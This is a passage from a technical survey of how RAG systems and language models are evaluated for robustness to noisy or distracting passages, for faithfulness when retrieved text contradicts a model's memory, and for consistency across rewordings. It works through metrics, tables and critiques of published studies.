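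Part of these gains may come from general skill rather than robustness, since Lee and colleagues report that RARE also improved performance without noise. They also made the hard negatives for training by the same procedure as those for the test, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of noise. Jia and Liang found this problem when they trained BiDAF on ADDSENT sentences, which raised its F1 on that test from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original.

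### Noise that removes the evidence

Lee and colleagues added noise to the input. Two other 2026 studies replaced retrieved passages with noise, which may also remove the answer.

Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 500 SQuAD questions through a RAG system with a small model, FLAN-T5-base. Each retrieved passage had a 10, 20 or 30% chance of being swapped for a random one. Averaged over four configurations, F1 fell from 0.548 to 0.442. Muthyam also recorded how often the model's input still contained the answer, and dividing one figure by the other gives the last column:

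| Noise | Input contains the answer | Mean F1 | F1 divided by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.2% | 0.548 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 60.4% | 0.485 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 54.1% | 0.442 | 0.82 |

The last column hardly changes. F1 and the share of inputs containing the answer both fell by 19%, so the missing evidence is enough to explain the whole decline in F1. The study is useful for measuring how much bad retrieval lowers F1, but it provides no evidence that the random passages distracted the model.

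Muthyam's runs without added noise provide better evidence of distraction. When the system retrieved five passages instead of three, the input contained the answer more often (79.6% against 74.9%), but mean F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.426. This evidence is still uncertain, because the longer inputs came close to the 512-token limit and the system may have truncated some of them.

The other study, by Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRIO*, compared eight RAG systems after replacing one or three of the top five passages with passages that ranked around 1,000th in the search. One of the systems was Search-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. TRIO-8B is the researchers' own system, which divides the work between three specially trained models, and DRAG has several copies of a model debate the evidence. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several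 facts, the exact-match scores were:

| System | Original passages | One replaced | Three replaced | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 18.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 16.9 points | 92% |
| TRIO-8B | 18.6% | 17.1% | 13.5% | 5.1 points | 27% |
| DRAG | 11.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 1.0 point | 9% |

Search-R1 lost the most of all eight systems, both here and on a second dataset, Bamboogle, where it fell from 46.4% to 16.0%. The other systems lost passages too, so missing evidence can't easily explain so large a gap. Ren and colleagues reasonably conclude that strong reasoning does not guarantee robustness. The noise test does not establish that training a model to search makes it fragile, because Search-R1 was the only system of its kind tested. Its losses were also uneven, coming mostly with the first replaced passage on Bamboogle and with the next two on MuSiQue.

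Ren and colleagues also describe TRIO as more robust than existing methods. That is true of accuracy under noise, but DRAG had the smaller drop by both of the other measures.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Average scores don't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. When ADDSENT made one of Jia and Liang's models fail, the model took its wrong answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. People who made mistakes on the same material did this in only 27.3% of cases, and most of their errors were ordinary slips. A model loses the same number of points for copying a false name from a distractor as for declining to answer, but the false name is much more likely to mislead a user.

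An average over random distractors also doesn't show how far scores can fall. For the four models above, mean F1 was 43.4 with a randomly chosen distractor sentence and 31.3 with the worst of up to five. The choice between average and worst case matters if anyone has a motive to plant misleading text, because they can also try several versions.

Scoring over repeated attempts can also hide the damage noise does. NoisyBench scores most of its datasets with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, often with k = 8. Suppose noise halves a model's chance of success on each attempt, from 50% to 25%. If the attempts are independent, pass@8 falls only from 99.6% to 90.0%, while a user who asks once faces the full 25-point drop.

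Finally, a drop in accuracy is a net figure, so it may be small because noise turned some right answers wrong and nearly as many wrong answers right.

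## Measuring faithfulness when the text contradicts memory

A noise test leaves the correct answer in the text, whereas a faithfulness test replaces it with a different one.

### Making a conflicting text

Shaier and colleagues made their conflicting texts in five steps:

1. Look for the reference answer in the text, word for word. If the text only paraphrases it, discard the question.
2. Replace the answer with a blank (a "mask").
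3. Let DistilBERT fill the blank. It is a masked language model, trained to predict missing words from the words on both sides.
4. Collect ten fills and throw out any that are identical to the original answer. Each remaining fill gives one conflicting text.
5. Change the answer key. When the model writes its own answer, the fill becomes the expected answer. In multiple choice, the fill replaces one of the wrong options, and the original answer stays on the list.

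The most common method is entity substitution, in which the tester replaces the answer in the text with another name, usually of the same type, as in the report that names Atwood instead of Ernaux. Other researchers negate the key sentence or have a language model write the conflicting passage.

Swapping a name is quick, but it can damage the text. If Bob Dylan replaces Ernaux, the report will still mention "her" novels. Shaier and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem and point out that bad grammar alone can lower a model's score. A masked language model picks a word that fits the sentence, but the word may not name a person. For example, it might fill the blank in "The prize went to ___" with "France".

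Both methods also leave traces of the old answer. The edited report may still describe a French writer, and if the tester replaced only the full name, a later "Ernaux" remains. A model that answers "Ernaux" may then be following the text closely. The London passage in Xie and colleagues' test had the same problem, because it still mentioned the Washington Monument.

Sometimes the edit creates no conflict. Step 4 removes only exact matches, so "America" can replace "United States", and a model that answers "United States" then counts as unfaithful. DistilBERT was also one of the six multiple-choice models in the study. It scored highest at following conflicting texts on the known MedMCQA questions (62.5%) and third highest on SciQ (73.0%), perhaps partly because it already assigned the new answers a high probability.

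The length of the text also matters. A single sentence such as "The 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature went to Margaret Atwood" gives the model one name to copy and no evidence to weigh. Short extracts can also suggest conflicts that the full documents resolve. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "When did Toyota first come?" that returned snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car. The paper therefore uses 512-token passages from the full pages.

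### Absurd texts and plausible ones

An edited text can also be too strange to believe. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, made this part of the test, and their subtitle imagines a moon made of marshmallows. Their benchmark has 4,992 questions, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it, and they fall into three tasks:

| Task | The text | Expected answer |
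|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Is relevant but lacks the detail needed | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | Consists of documents that contradict each other | A report of the conflict |
| Counterfactual | Contradicts common sense or world knowledge | The text's answer |

Only the counterfactual task measures faithfulness as defined here, and it has only about 1,000 of the questions. A model could ignore every counterfactual text and still score close to 80% overall. *Thomson* (2026) bases its FaithEval score on just the other two tasks, because they resemble legal work. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations, reports that models do particularly badly on the counterfactual task, where they often rely on common sense instead of the text. It also reports that a response is scored as correct if it contains the expected answer. A response that repeats the text's claim and then calls it false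 could therefore pass.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varies how far the text departs from the truth. Its more than 1,200 questions come from six domains: drugs, news, records, years, names and locations. In the first four, the changes are numerical, so a dose of 20 mg might become 22 mg or 200 mg. Names and locations have three levels of change. The benchmark tests whether a model ignores a wrong text when its own answer was right, and whether it accepts a correct text when its own answer was wrong.

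Even recent models are much more likely to accept a text that contradicts their memory if the text is plausible. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, gave five models texts from FaithEval, texts from an older benchmark, and new documents that argued for a plausible wrong answer to an advanced exam question. The models accepted the FaithEval texts least often and the new documents most often. The same model will therefore tend to get a lower faithfulness score on absurd texts than on believable ones.

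### Scoring long answers claim by claim

All of these tests have one short expected answer. A long answer can follow the text in one sentence and depart from it in the next, so *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores each claim separately. A language model splits the response and the reference answer into claims, then checks which texts support each claim.

Suppose that someone asks who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature and wants some background. The search returns the report on Ernaux and the profile of Gurnah. The reference answer contains four claims: Ernaux won, she was born in 1940, she is French, and she writes about her own life. The report contains all of these except the year of birth, and it wrongly gives Paris as her birthplace. The model's response also makes four claims:

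| Claim in the response | In the reference answer? | In the retrieved texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ernaux won the 2022 prize | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in 1940 | Yes | No |
| She was born in Paris | No | Yes |
| She has won the Booker Prize | No | No |

R is the set of claims in the response, G the set in the reference answer, and T the set that the retrieved texts support. T consists of T₁, the claims from passages that contain at least one reference claim (here the report), and T₂, the claims from passages that contain none (here the profile of Gurnah). ∩ means "in both", \ means "but not in", ∪ means "in either", and |R| is the number of claims in R.

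| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|R ∩ T\| / \|R\| | 2/4 = 50% |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | \|(R ∩ T₁) \ G\| / \|R\| | 1/4 = 25% |
| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | \|(R ∩ T₂) \ G\| / \|R\| | 0/4 = 0% |
| Hallucination | \|R \ (G ∪ T)\| / \|R\| | 1/4 = 25% |
| Self-knowledge | \|(R ∩ G) \ T\| / \|R\| | 1/4 = 25% |
| Context utilisation | \|G ∩ T ∩ R\| / \|G ∩ T\| | 1/3 = 33% |

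Context utilisation has a different denominator because it measures how much of the useful material the model used. The response used one of the three reference claims in the report. Faithfulness, hallucination and self-knowledge always add up to 100%, since every claim in the response is either in the retrieved texts (faithfulness) or the model's own, and the model's own claims are either wrong (hallucination) or right (self-knowledge).

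The Paris claim raises both faithfulness, which is good, and noise sensitivity, which is bad. A claim counts as wrong here if it is missing from the reference answer, even if it is true. For example, Ernaux did work as a teacher, but if the report mentioned this and the model repeated it, the claim would also count toward noise sensitivity.

Ru and colleagues tested eight RAG systems, built from two search methods and four language models, on 4,162 questions. Faithfulness was 88 to 96%, hallucination 3 to 10%, and self-knowledge 1 to 3%. Relevant noise sensitivity was 26 to 37%, much higher than irrelevant noise sensitivity, which was 3 to 6%. They conclude that models rely on a relevant passage as a whole, and that the open models tend to do so indiscriminately. Some of the measured relevant noise sensitivity may come from true details that the reference answers left out.

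They also compared their scores with human preferences on 280 pairs of responses. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators. But the annotators judged correctness, completeness and overall quality, so this only indirectly supports the six measures in the table.

High faithfulness on ordinary documents doesn't show that a model would follow a text that contradicts its memory. Testing this requires an edited text, and the labels then depend on the answer key. Suppose the tester changes "Ernaux" to "Atwood" in a report and the model still answers "Ernaux". That answer counts as self-knowledge if the key still has Ernaux, but as a hallucination if the tester has changed the key to Atwood too.

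### Which answer is right?

Researchers disagree about whether to change the answer key to match the text. Shaier and colleagues change it because the world changes. They give the example of medicine, where new treatments keep appearing and a flexible model may be more useful than a knowledgeable one. A model that answers from memory whenever its documents contradict it would also defeat the purpose of RAG. Hagström and colleagues likewise count adopting the text's answer as success in CUB.

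The case for keeping the original key is that retrieved texts can be wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that advised people in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce because it had faithfully followed a joke in a forum thread.

Chen and colleagues took this side in their counterfactual test, part of a benchmark known as RGB. The model first answers without documents and then with documents that contain a false answer. The test records its accuracy both times, how often it points out the error (the detection rate), and how often it gives the right answer after doing so (the correction rate). Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, reran it on two older models:

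| Model | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with false documents | Detection rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 9% | 7% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 77% | 100% |

The two models differ greatly in accuracy, but the other columns are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5's correction rate probably comes from four questions out of seven, since the percentages suggest a test of about 100 questions. GPT-4o-mini reportedly detected 77% of the errors and corrected all of those, so its accuracy should be at least 77%, but it was 71%. The gap is much wider with one of the researchers' own systems, which turns the documents into a network of linked facts before the model sees them. With that system, GPT-4o-mini detected 100% of the errors and had a correction rate of 86%, but its accuracy was only 35%. These mismatches mean that the measures can't all be based on the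 same way of counting right answers.

In another version of that system, the prompt restricted GPT-4o-mini to answering from the documents, and its accuracy fell to 0% under the original answer key. The model was following the prompt, and scoring the same answers with a key changed to match the documents might show nearly perfect faithfulness.

Yang and colleagues also keep the original key in RAGStress. They had a language model corrupt documents in four ways, each at three levels of severity, and tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions. A factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. A contradiction asserts a wrong answer outright. A numeric typo alters a figure but keeps the letter of the correct option. The last type, "relevance poisoning", is meant to replace the content with filler on the same topic. The prompt was neutral and gave no warning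 about errors. Averaged over the three levels, the models got these percentages of the questions right:

| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Filler | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
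| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

The models perform almost equally well with clean documents and differ mainly when the documents contain false information. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without documents but did far worse with factual corruption, so a model that can answer a question from memory may still get it wrong when a document contradicts that answer. The severity of the contradiction mattered less than expected. Sonnet 4 did worst with moderate contradictions (41.1%) and about equally well with subtle and obvious ones (about 56%). However, a language model assigned these severity levels, and no human checked them.

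The filler results look wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42% of the questions correctly from memory, but 94% when given documents that were supposed to contain nothing useful. Most of these documents must still have revealed the answer, so this column can't support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that off-topic content is easier to discard than fluent misinformation.

The mixed condition is also milder than it sounds. The search could return any version of a document, and about 79% of the passages it returned were corrupted, but numeric typos and filler mostly leave the right answer in place. If the search returned all four types of corruption equally often, about 60% of the passages still supported the right answer.

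If the answer key counted the documents' answers as correct, the ranking for factual corruption would probably reverse. Qwen3-32B answered 70% of these questions wrongly, presumably in most cases with the answer in the documents, so it would be among the most faithful models. Opus 4.6 would be the least faithful. Both rankings would be legitimate, because the two camps interpret edited text differently. Shaier and colleagues treat it as new information, while Yang and colleagues treat it as an error in the files. A model often can't tell which it is, so no fixed rule for choosing between the documents and its memory can satisfy both camps.

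### Weighing the text against memory

Pham and Tran turn this last point into a theorem. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, and π is the share of texts whose answer is right. A model that always follows the text scores π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1 on average. A model that always follows its memory, and is right 60% of the time, averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 whatever π is. Following the text is therefore clearly better when 90% of the texts are right, since it scores 0.8, and clearly worse when only 30% are right, since it scores −0.4.

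The score of any fixed rule is linear in π. Someone who knows π can choose the best rule for that value, so they never do worse than with any single rule and often do better.

Pham and Tran use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the text is to be right on a single question. Suppose that either the text's answer or the model's is right, and that in a well-kept archive the text is right in nine conflicts out of ten. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 for the text. Suppose also that the model repeats its own answer every time it is asked, which is four times as common when its memory is right as when it is wrong. The odds fall to 9 to 4, so the text still has a 69% chance of being right. On a forum where the text is right in only half of the conflicts, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the text is right.

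The size of the disagreement between text and memory is not a reliable sign of whether the model's own answer is right. The AdaCAD method pushes a model harder towards the text the more the text changes its predictions. When the text was wrong, the average push was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). When the model knew the answer but the text was wrong, it answered incorrectly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

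Pham and Tran's system collects the model's knowledge as short notes over six runs and estimates how likely each note is to be true. It then adjusts the candidate answers for π and answers only if the best one is more likely than not to be right. They tested it on GRACE, a benchmark they built by keeping each question fixed and changing only the facts supplied with it. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The system scored 45.3 with a Qwen model, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.5.

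Results were weaker on other data. In a preregistered test on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an alteration, the Llama version scored −29.1, better than most of the other methods but worse than one that ignored the documents, which scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where the model's memory was usually wrong, the Qwen version scored 2.0 and the plain model 11.4. The user must also supply π. The researchers knew it for GRACE because they had altered the facts themselves, but few people know what share of their company's documents are wrong.

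### Disclosing the conflict

A model can also report the disagreement and let the user decide. Luo and colleagues measured how often models do this, using only questions that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document.

With multiple-choice questions, only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict. GPT-5.4 did so most often. In most failures, the model adopted the document's answer without mentioning a problem. Sometimes, especially with the Gemini and Qwen models, the response mentioned the conflict but still adopted the false answer. Gemini and the two open models also noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation for the user, and many chat programs hide the reasoning.

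The researchers then put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. Across all five models, the flagging rate fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. Users can spot absurd claims themselves, so they most need warnings about the plausible ones.

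If a model discloses that the text conflicts with its memory, no one has to decide in advance which source is right. But some models also raised doubts about correct documents, and a model that questions everything soon becomes tiresome. Disclosure is also hard to score with the usual metrics. The answer "The report names Atwood, but I recall that Ernaux won" fails exact match whether the key is Atwood or Ernaux, and passes with either key if the scorer only checks whether the expected name appears.

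### Responding to the type of conflict

Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why sources disagree. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, is about disagreement among search results, not between a text and memory, but the same question arises about which source to believe. Expert annotators sorted 458 queries into five types:

| Type | Queries | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer without hedging |
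| Complementary information | 115 | One answer that combines the parts |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | 115 | A neutral summary of the debate |
| Outdated information | 62 | The most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | The reliable answer, ignoring the false source |

With an ordinary prompt, 59 to 68% of the responses had the expected form. Giving the models the true type of conflict raised this share by 24 percentage points on average, so they could mostly respond as expected once they had the type. Having them identify the type first raised it by only 9 points, and the best model identified the type correctly 65% of the time. Debates were the hardest type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, handled 36% of them as expected with an ordinary prompt and 88% when given the type.

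A real answer may also contain several claims, only some of them in dispute. *Consensus or Conflict* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores whether a response shows which pairs of answers conflict. Its 269 questions with conflicting answers come from fact-checking data, where the sources already disagreed and didn't have to be edited to create a conflict. The eight models tested often failed to separate the disputed answers from the compatible ones. Some gave only one answer, and others tried to reconcile claims that can't both be true.

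In the dispute over the key, the counts in CONFLICTS favour Shaier and colleagues' picture of a changing world, because outdated sources were twelve times as common as misinformation. But Cattan and colleagues chose some of their queries because the answers change quickly, and search engines already rank unreliable pages lower. The ratio could be very different in a company's neglected files. CONFLICTS also has only five cases of misinformation, which is far too few to test how models deal with it, and Cattan and colleagues report them together with the outdated sources.

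### Reading a score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions whose answers it knows, each with a text that supports a different answer. It adopts the text's answer 75 times, 15 of them with a warning, and keeps its own answer 25 times, 20 of them with a mention of the conflict. Its faithfulness is therefore 75%, its accuracy under the original answer key is 25%, and its disclosure rate is 35%. The tester must specify what the texts were supposed to be before judging any of these rates good or bad.

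Above all, a test should state whether an altered text represents an update or an error, and whether anything in the input indicates which. A date, a named source or an instruction to trust the documents can make one answer clearly better. Without such a cue, the score only measures the model's tendency to favor the text or its memory. A test that mixes true and false texts should also give their proportions and report results for each group separately.

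The tester also has to describe how the text was edited, how plausible the new claim is, how long the text is, and how much of the old answer remains. They should also say how they picked out the known questions.

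## Measuring consistency, and how it relates to accuracy

A consistency test needs no answer key, so testers do not have to settle disputes over which answer is right. They still have to choose what to vary and how to turn a set of answers into a score.

### What changes between the answers

| Comparison | What changes | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | Only the random choice of words | The model has no settled answer |
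| Paraphrases | The wording of the question | The answer depends on the wording |
| No text and irrelevant text | An irrelevant text appears | The text influenced the answer |

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the choice isn't random, so repeated samples are practically identical. Faghih and colleagues removed this randomness when they compared paraphrases, so that only the wording could change the answer.

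A tester who leaves randomness in a model's answers needs a baseline for how often they change when the question is repeated word for word. Suppose a model changes its answer to 10% of the questions when asked twice in the same words, and to 12% when asked in two different wordings. The change in wording then accounts for only about two percentage points. Testers need the same baseline when they measure how often adding irrelevant text changes the answers.

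Some studies vary several factors at once. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, put each question to a model in 24 configurations. These combined two prompt wordings, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings at both ends). A single score for all 24 can't show which factor made an answer change.

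Testers also need a rule for when two answers are the same. With fixed options, comparing the strings is enough. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count two free-form answers as the same if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues record only whether an answer is right, wrong or not attempted, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

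### From answers to a score

Suppose a tester asks a model who won four Nobel Prizes in Literature, each in five wordings and without any text:

| Prize | Correct answer | The model's five answers | Pairwise agreement | Same answer every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ernaux | Ernaux ×5 | 100% | Yes |
| 2021 | Gurnah | Gurnah ×4, Soyinka ×1 | 60% | No |
| 2020 | Glück | Glück ×1, Atwood ×2, Murakami ×2 | 20% | No |
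| 2019 | Handke | Murakami ×5 | 100% | Yes |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of versions that get the same answer. If a question has n versions and nₐ of them get answer a, then

pairwise agreement = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different answers. For the 2021 prize this is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 60%, and the average over the four questions is 70%.

Strict agreement gives a question 1 if all n versions get the same answer and 0 otherwise:

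strict agreement = (questions with only one answer across all versions) / (all questions).

Here it is 2/4 = 50%. A comparison between no text and one irrelevant text has only two versions, so the two measures are identical.

Faghih and colleagues use a slightly different formula for pairwise disagreement, 1 − Σpₐ², where pₐ is the share of versions that get answer a. It also counts each version as paired with itself, which makes agreement look a little higher when there are few versions (68% instead of 60% for the 2021 prize).

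The choice of labels can matter more than the choice of formula. If the tester records only right and wrong, pairwise agreement on the 2020 prize rises from 20% to 60%, because Atwood and Murakami are both wrong and so count as the same answer. Faghih and colleagues scored their mathematics questions both ways. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3 8B's pairwise disagreement was 11% with right/wrong labels and 45% when each different wrong number counted as a separate answer.

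Refusals can make a model look stable too. Llama 3.1 8B had a pairwise disagreement of 2% on SimpleQA's factual questions, compared with 14% for GPT-4.1. But Llama declined to answer 96% of the questions and got 1% right, while GPT-4.1 got 38% right.

### Best case, average and worst case

To connect consistency with accuracy, Faghih and colleagues define three measures over the versions of each question:

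- **Maximum capability:** the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one version.
- **Expected capability:** the average share of versions that it answers correctly.
- **Reliable capability:** the share of questions that it answers correctly in every version.

In the Nobel example, the model gives the right name at least once for three of the four prizes, so its maximum capability is 75%. Ten of its 20 answers are right, so its expected capability is 50%. It is right every time only for the 2022 prize, so its reliable capability is 25%. Strict agreement is twice as high as reliable capability because it also counts the 2019 prize, for which the model gives the same wrong name five times.

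On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the three measures were far apart:

| Model | Maximum | Expected | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.5% | 61.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, with extended reasoning | 87.6% | 80.3% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.0% | 38.6% | 16.9% |

GPT-4.1 could answer 27% of the questions in some wordings but not in others. Extended reasoning narrowed the gap for Qwen3 32B, although the two rows for that model cover somewhat different sets of questions. (The figures for mathematics are harder to use. Faghih and colleagues report GPT-4.1's reliable capability on GSM8K, a set of school problems, as 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another.)

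Maximum and reliable capability also depend on how many wordings the tester tries, because each new wording can only raise the first and lower the second. A worst-case score from five wordings is therefore not comparable with one from ten. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer wrongly. On factual questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in the original wording, one such paraphrase produced a wrong answer in 9.9% of cases, and at least one of five did so in 26.0%. If the five paraphrases failed independently, the second figure would be about 41%. If the same questions failed every time, it would stay near 10%. The actual figure is between these, so some questions are much more sensitive to rewording than others.

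A bad paraphrase can also make a model look inconsistent when it has correctly answered a different question. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs, and on GSM8K the human judgements matched the automatic filter 92.4% of the time. With about eight paraphrases per question, even a few errors could affect many questions under a strict measure. When they required a second, stronger model to approve each paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The share of GSM8K questions on which the original answer differed from the majority answer then fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faghih and colleagues rightly say that their overall conclusions hold under the stricter filter, but for the strongest models a good part of the measured inconsistency may have come from bad paraphrases.

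They take the gap between maximum capability and ordinary accuracy as evidence that models can answer more questions correctly than a single wording shows. To elicit some of these answers, they had models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models got more answers right, but some also got many more wrong. GPT-3.5 declined to answer far less often, so its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong ones from 39.5% to 68.2%, which most users would not consider an improvement.

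### Agreement by chance

Strict agreement over many versions is a demanding test. If a model is right 95% of the time, independently on each of 24 versions, the probability that it is right on all of them is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. At 80% accuracy, that probability is below 1%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use this calculation as a baseline. On IMDB, where the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, their models were 95 to 97% accurate. The baseline predicts strict agreement of 33 to 54%, but the models achieved 81 to 94%, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider far from trivial.

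But the baseline assumes that every review is equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the reviews right and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the others. Its accuracy is still 95%, but its strict agreement is about 90%. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that errors are concentrated on certain reviews, as we would expect, and not that the model is also robust.

A model with 95% accuracy could in principle have any level of strict agreement. Its agreement would be 100% if it were right on the same 95% of questions every time and always repeated the same wrong answer on each of the rest. It could also get at least one of its 24 answers to every question wrong, which would bring strict agreement down to 0%. Pairwise agreement is more limited, because Faghih and colleagues' formula implies that it can't fall below the square of average accuracy. A model that is right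 95% of the time must therefore have a pairwise agreement of at least 90%, while at 45% accuracy the minimum is only 20%. Some of the link between accuracy and consistency is therefore arithmetic, and this effect is strongest when accuracy is high.

Weak models can also get fairly high consistency scores by chance. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) measures consistency as the share of prompts that get the most common answer. With five prompts, a model that picks at random averages about 0.50 if there are four options and about 0.56 if there are three. A score of 0.70 is therefore only about 0.20 above chance with four options and 0.14 with three.

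One remedy is to rescale the score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs each task several times and computes (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This equals twice the pairwise agreement on success or failure, minus one. It gives 0 to a model that succeeds half the time and 1 to a model that always succeeds or always fails. At p = 0.9, pairwise agreement is 0.82 but the rescaled score is 0.64.

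### Does consistency follow from accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues come close to arguing that testers needn't measure consistency because accuracy predicts it well enough. They tested nine open models on six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science, with 100 questions from each. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in strict agreement across the 54 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that robustness comes much more from mastering a task than from any general trait of the model, and that measuring it separately may deserve less emphasis.

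The 92.4% figure pools easy and hard datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. About 87% of the variance in accuracy was between datasets, and only 13% between models on the same dataset. Hard questions lower both accuracy and agreement for every model, which alone produces a strong overall correlation.

An invented example shows how little the pooled figure can say about models:

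| Model | Easy set: accuracy | Easy set: strict agreement | Hard set: accuracy | Hard set: strict agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| B | 94% | 85% | 45% | 30% |
| C | 96% | 70% | 50% | 15% |

Within each set, the correlation between accuracy and strict agreement is exactly zero, but when all six points are pooled, accuracy explains 92% of the variance in strict agreement. Someone who relied on the pooled figure would choose model C for its accuracy and miss that model B is 15 points more consistent on both sets.

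Real models with similar accuracy can differ by as much in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, within a point of each other. Their strict agreement was 78% and 56% respectively, a gap that would rarely arise by chance even with only 100 questions. Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than either, at 88%, but its strict agreement was 70.4 points above its chance baseline. That puts its strict agreement at about 75%, far above that of gpt-oss-20b. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention the gpt-oss gap, but treat such differences as modest next to the overall trend.

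They also cite ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, where robustness and performance had a correlation of 0.91 across datasets. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, −1 that one falls as the other rises, and 0 that there is no such relation.) Within individual datasets, the relationship varies. On WikiTableQuestions, the more accurate models were clearly more robust. On FinQA, which covers financial reports, the correlation across 14 models is about −0.1, and the most robust model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 4%. ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on a question varies, so a model that fails every time counts as robust.

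The figures from Faghih and colleagues allow a fairer test because they cover the same 13 models on each dataset. On TruthfulQA, without any pooling, accuracy and pairwise disagreement have a correlation of about −0.87, so the more accurate models tended to be more consistent. On SimpleQA, the correlation is about 0.1. Most of the models answered very few SimpleQA questions correctly, and they differed in how consistently they declined to answer.

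Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are therefore partly right. Accuracy can be a good guide to consistency within a dataset, but how good a guide it is varies between datasets, and testers can only find out by measuring both.

### Weak models that never change their answer

At low accuracy, a model's wrong answers can be scattered or always the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found signs of both. For models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, accuracy and agreement over six wordings had a correlation of 0.79. For models with up to 15 billion parameters it was −0.51, so the least accurate small models tended to be the most consistent. Plotted together, the points form a U. (Both correlations again pool six datasets.)

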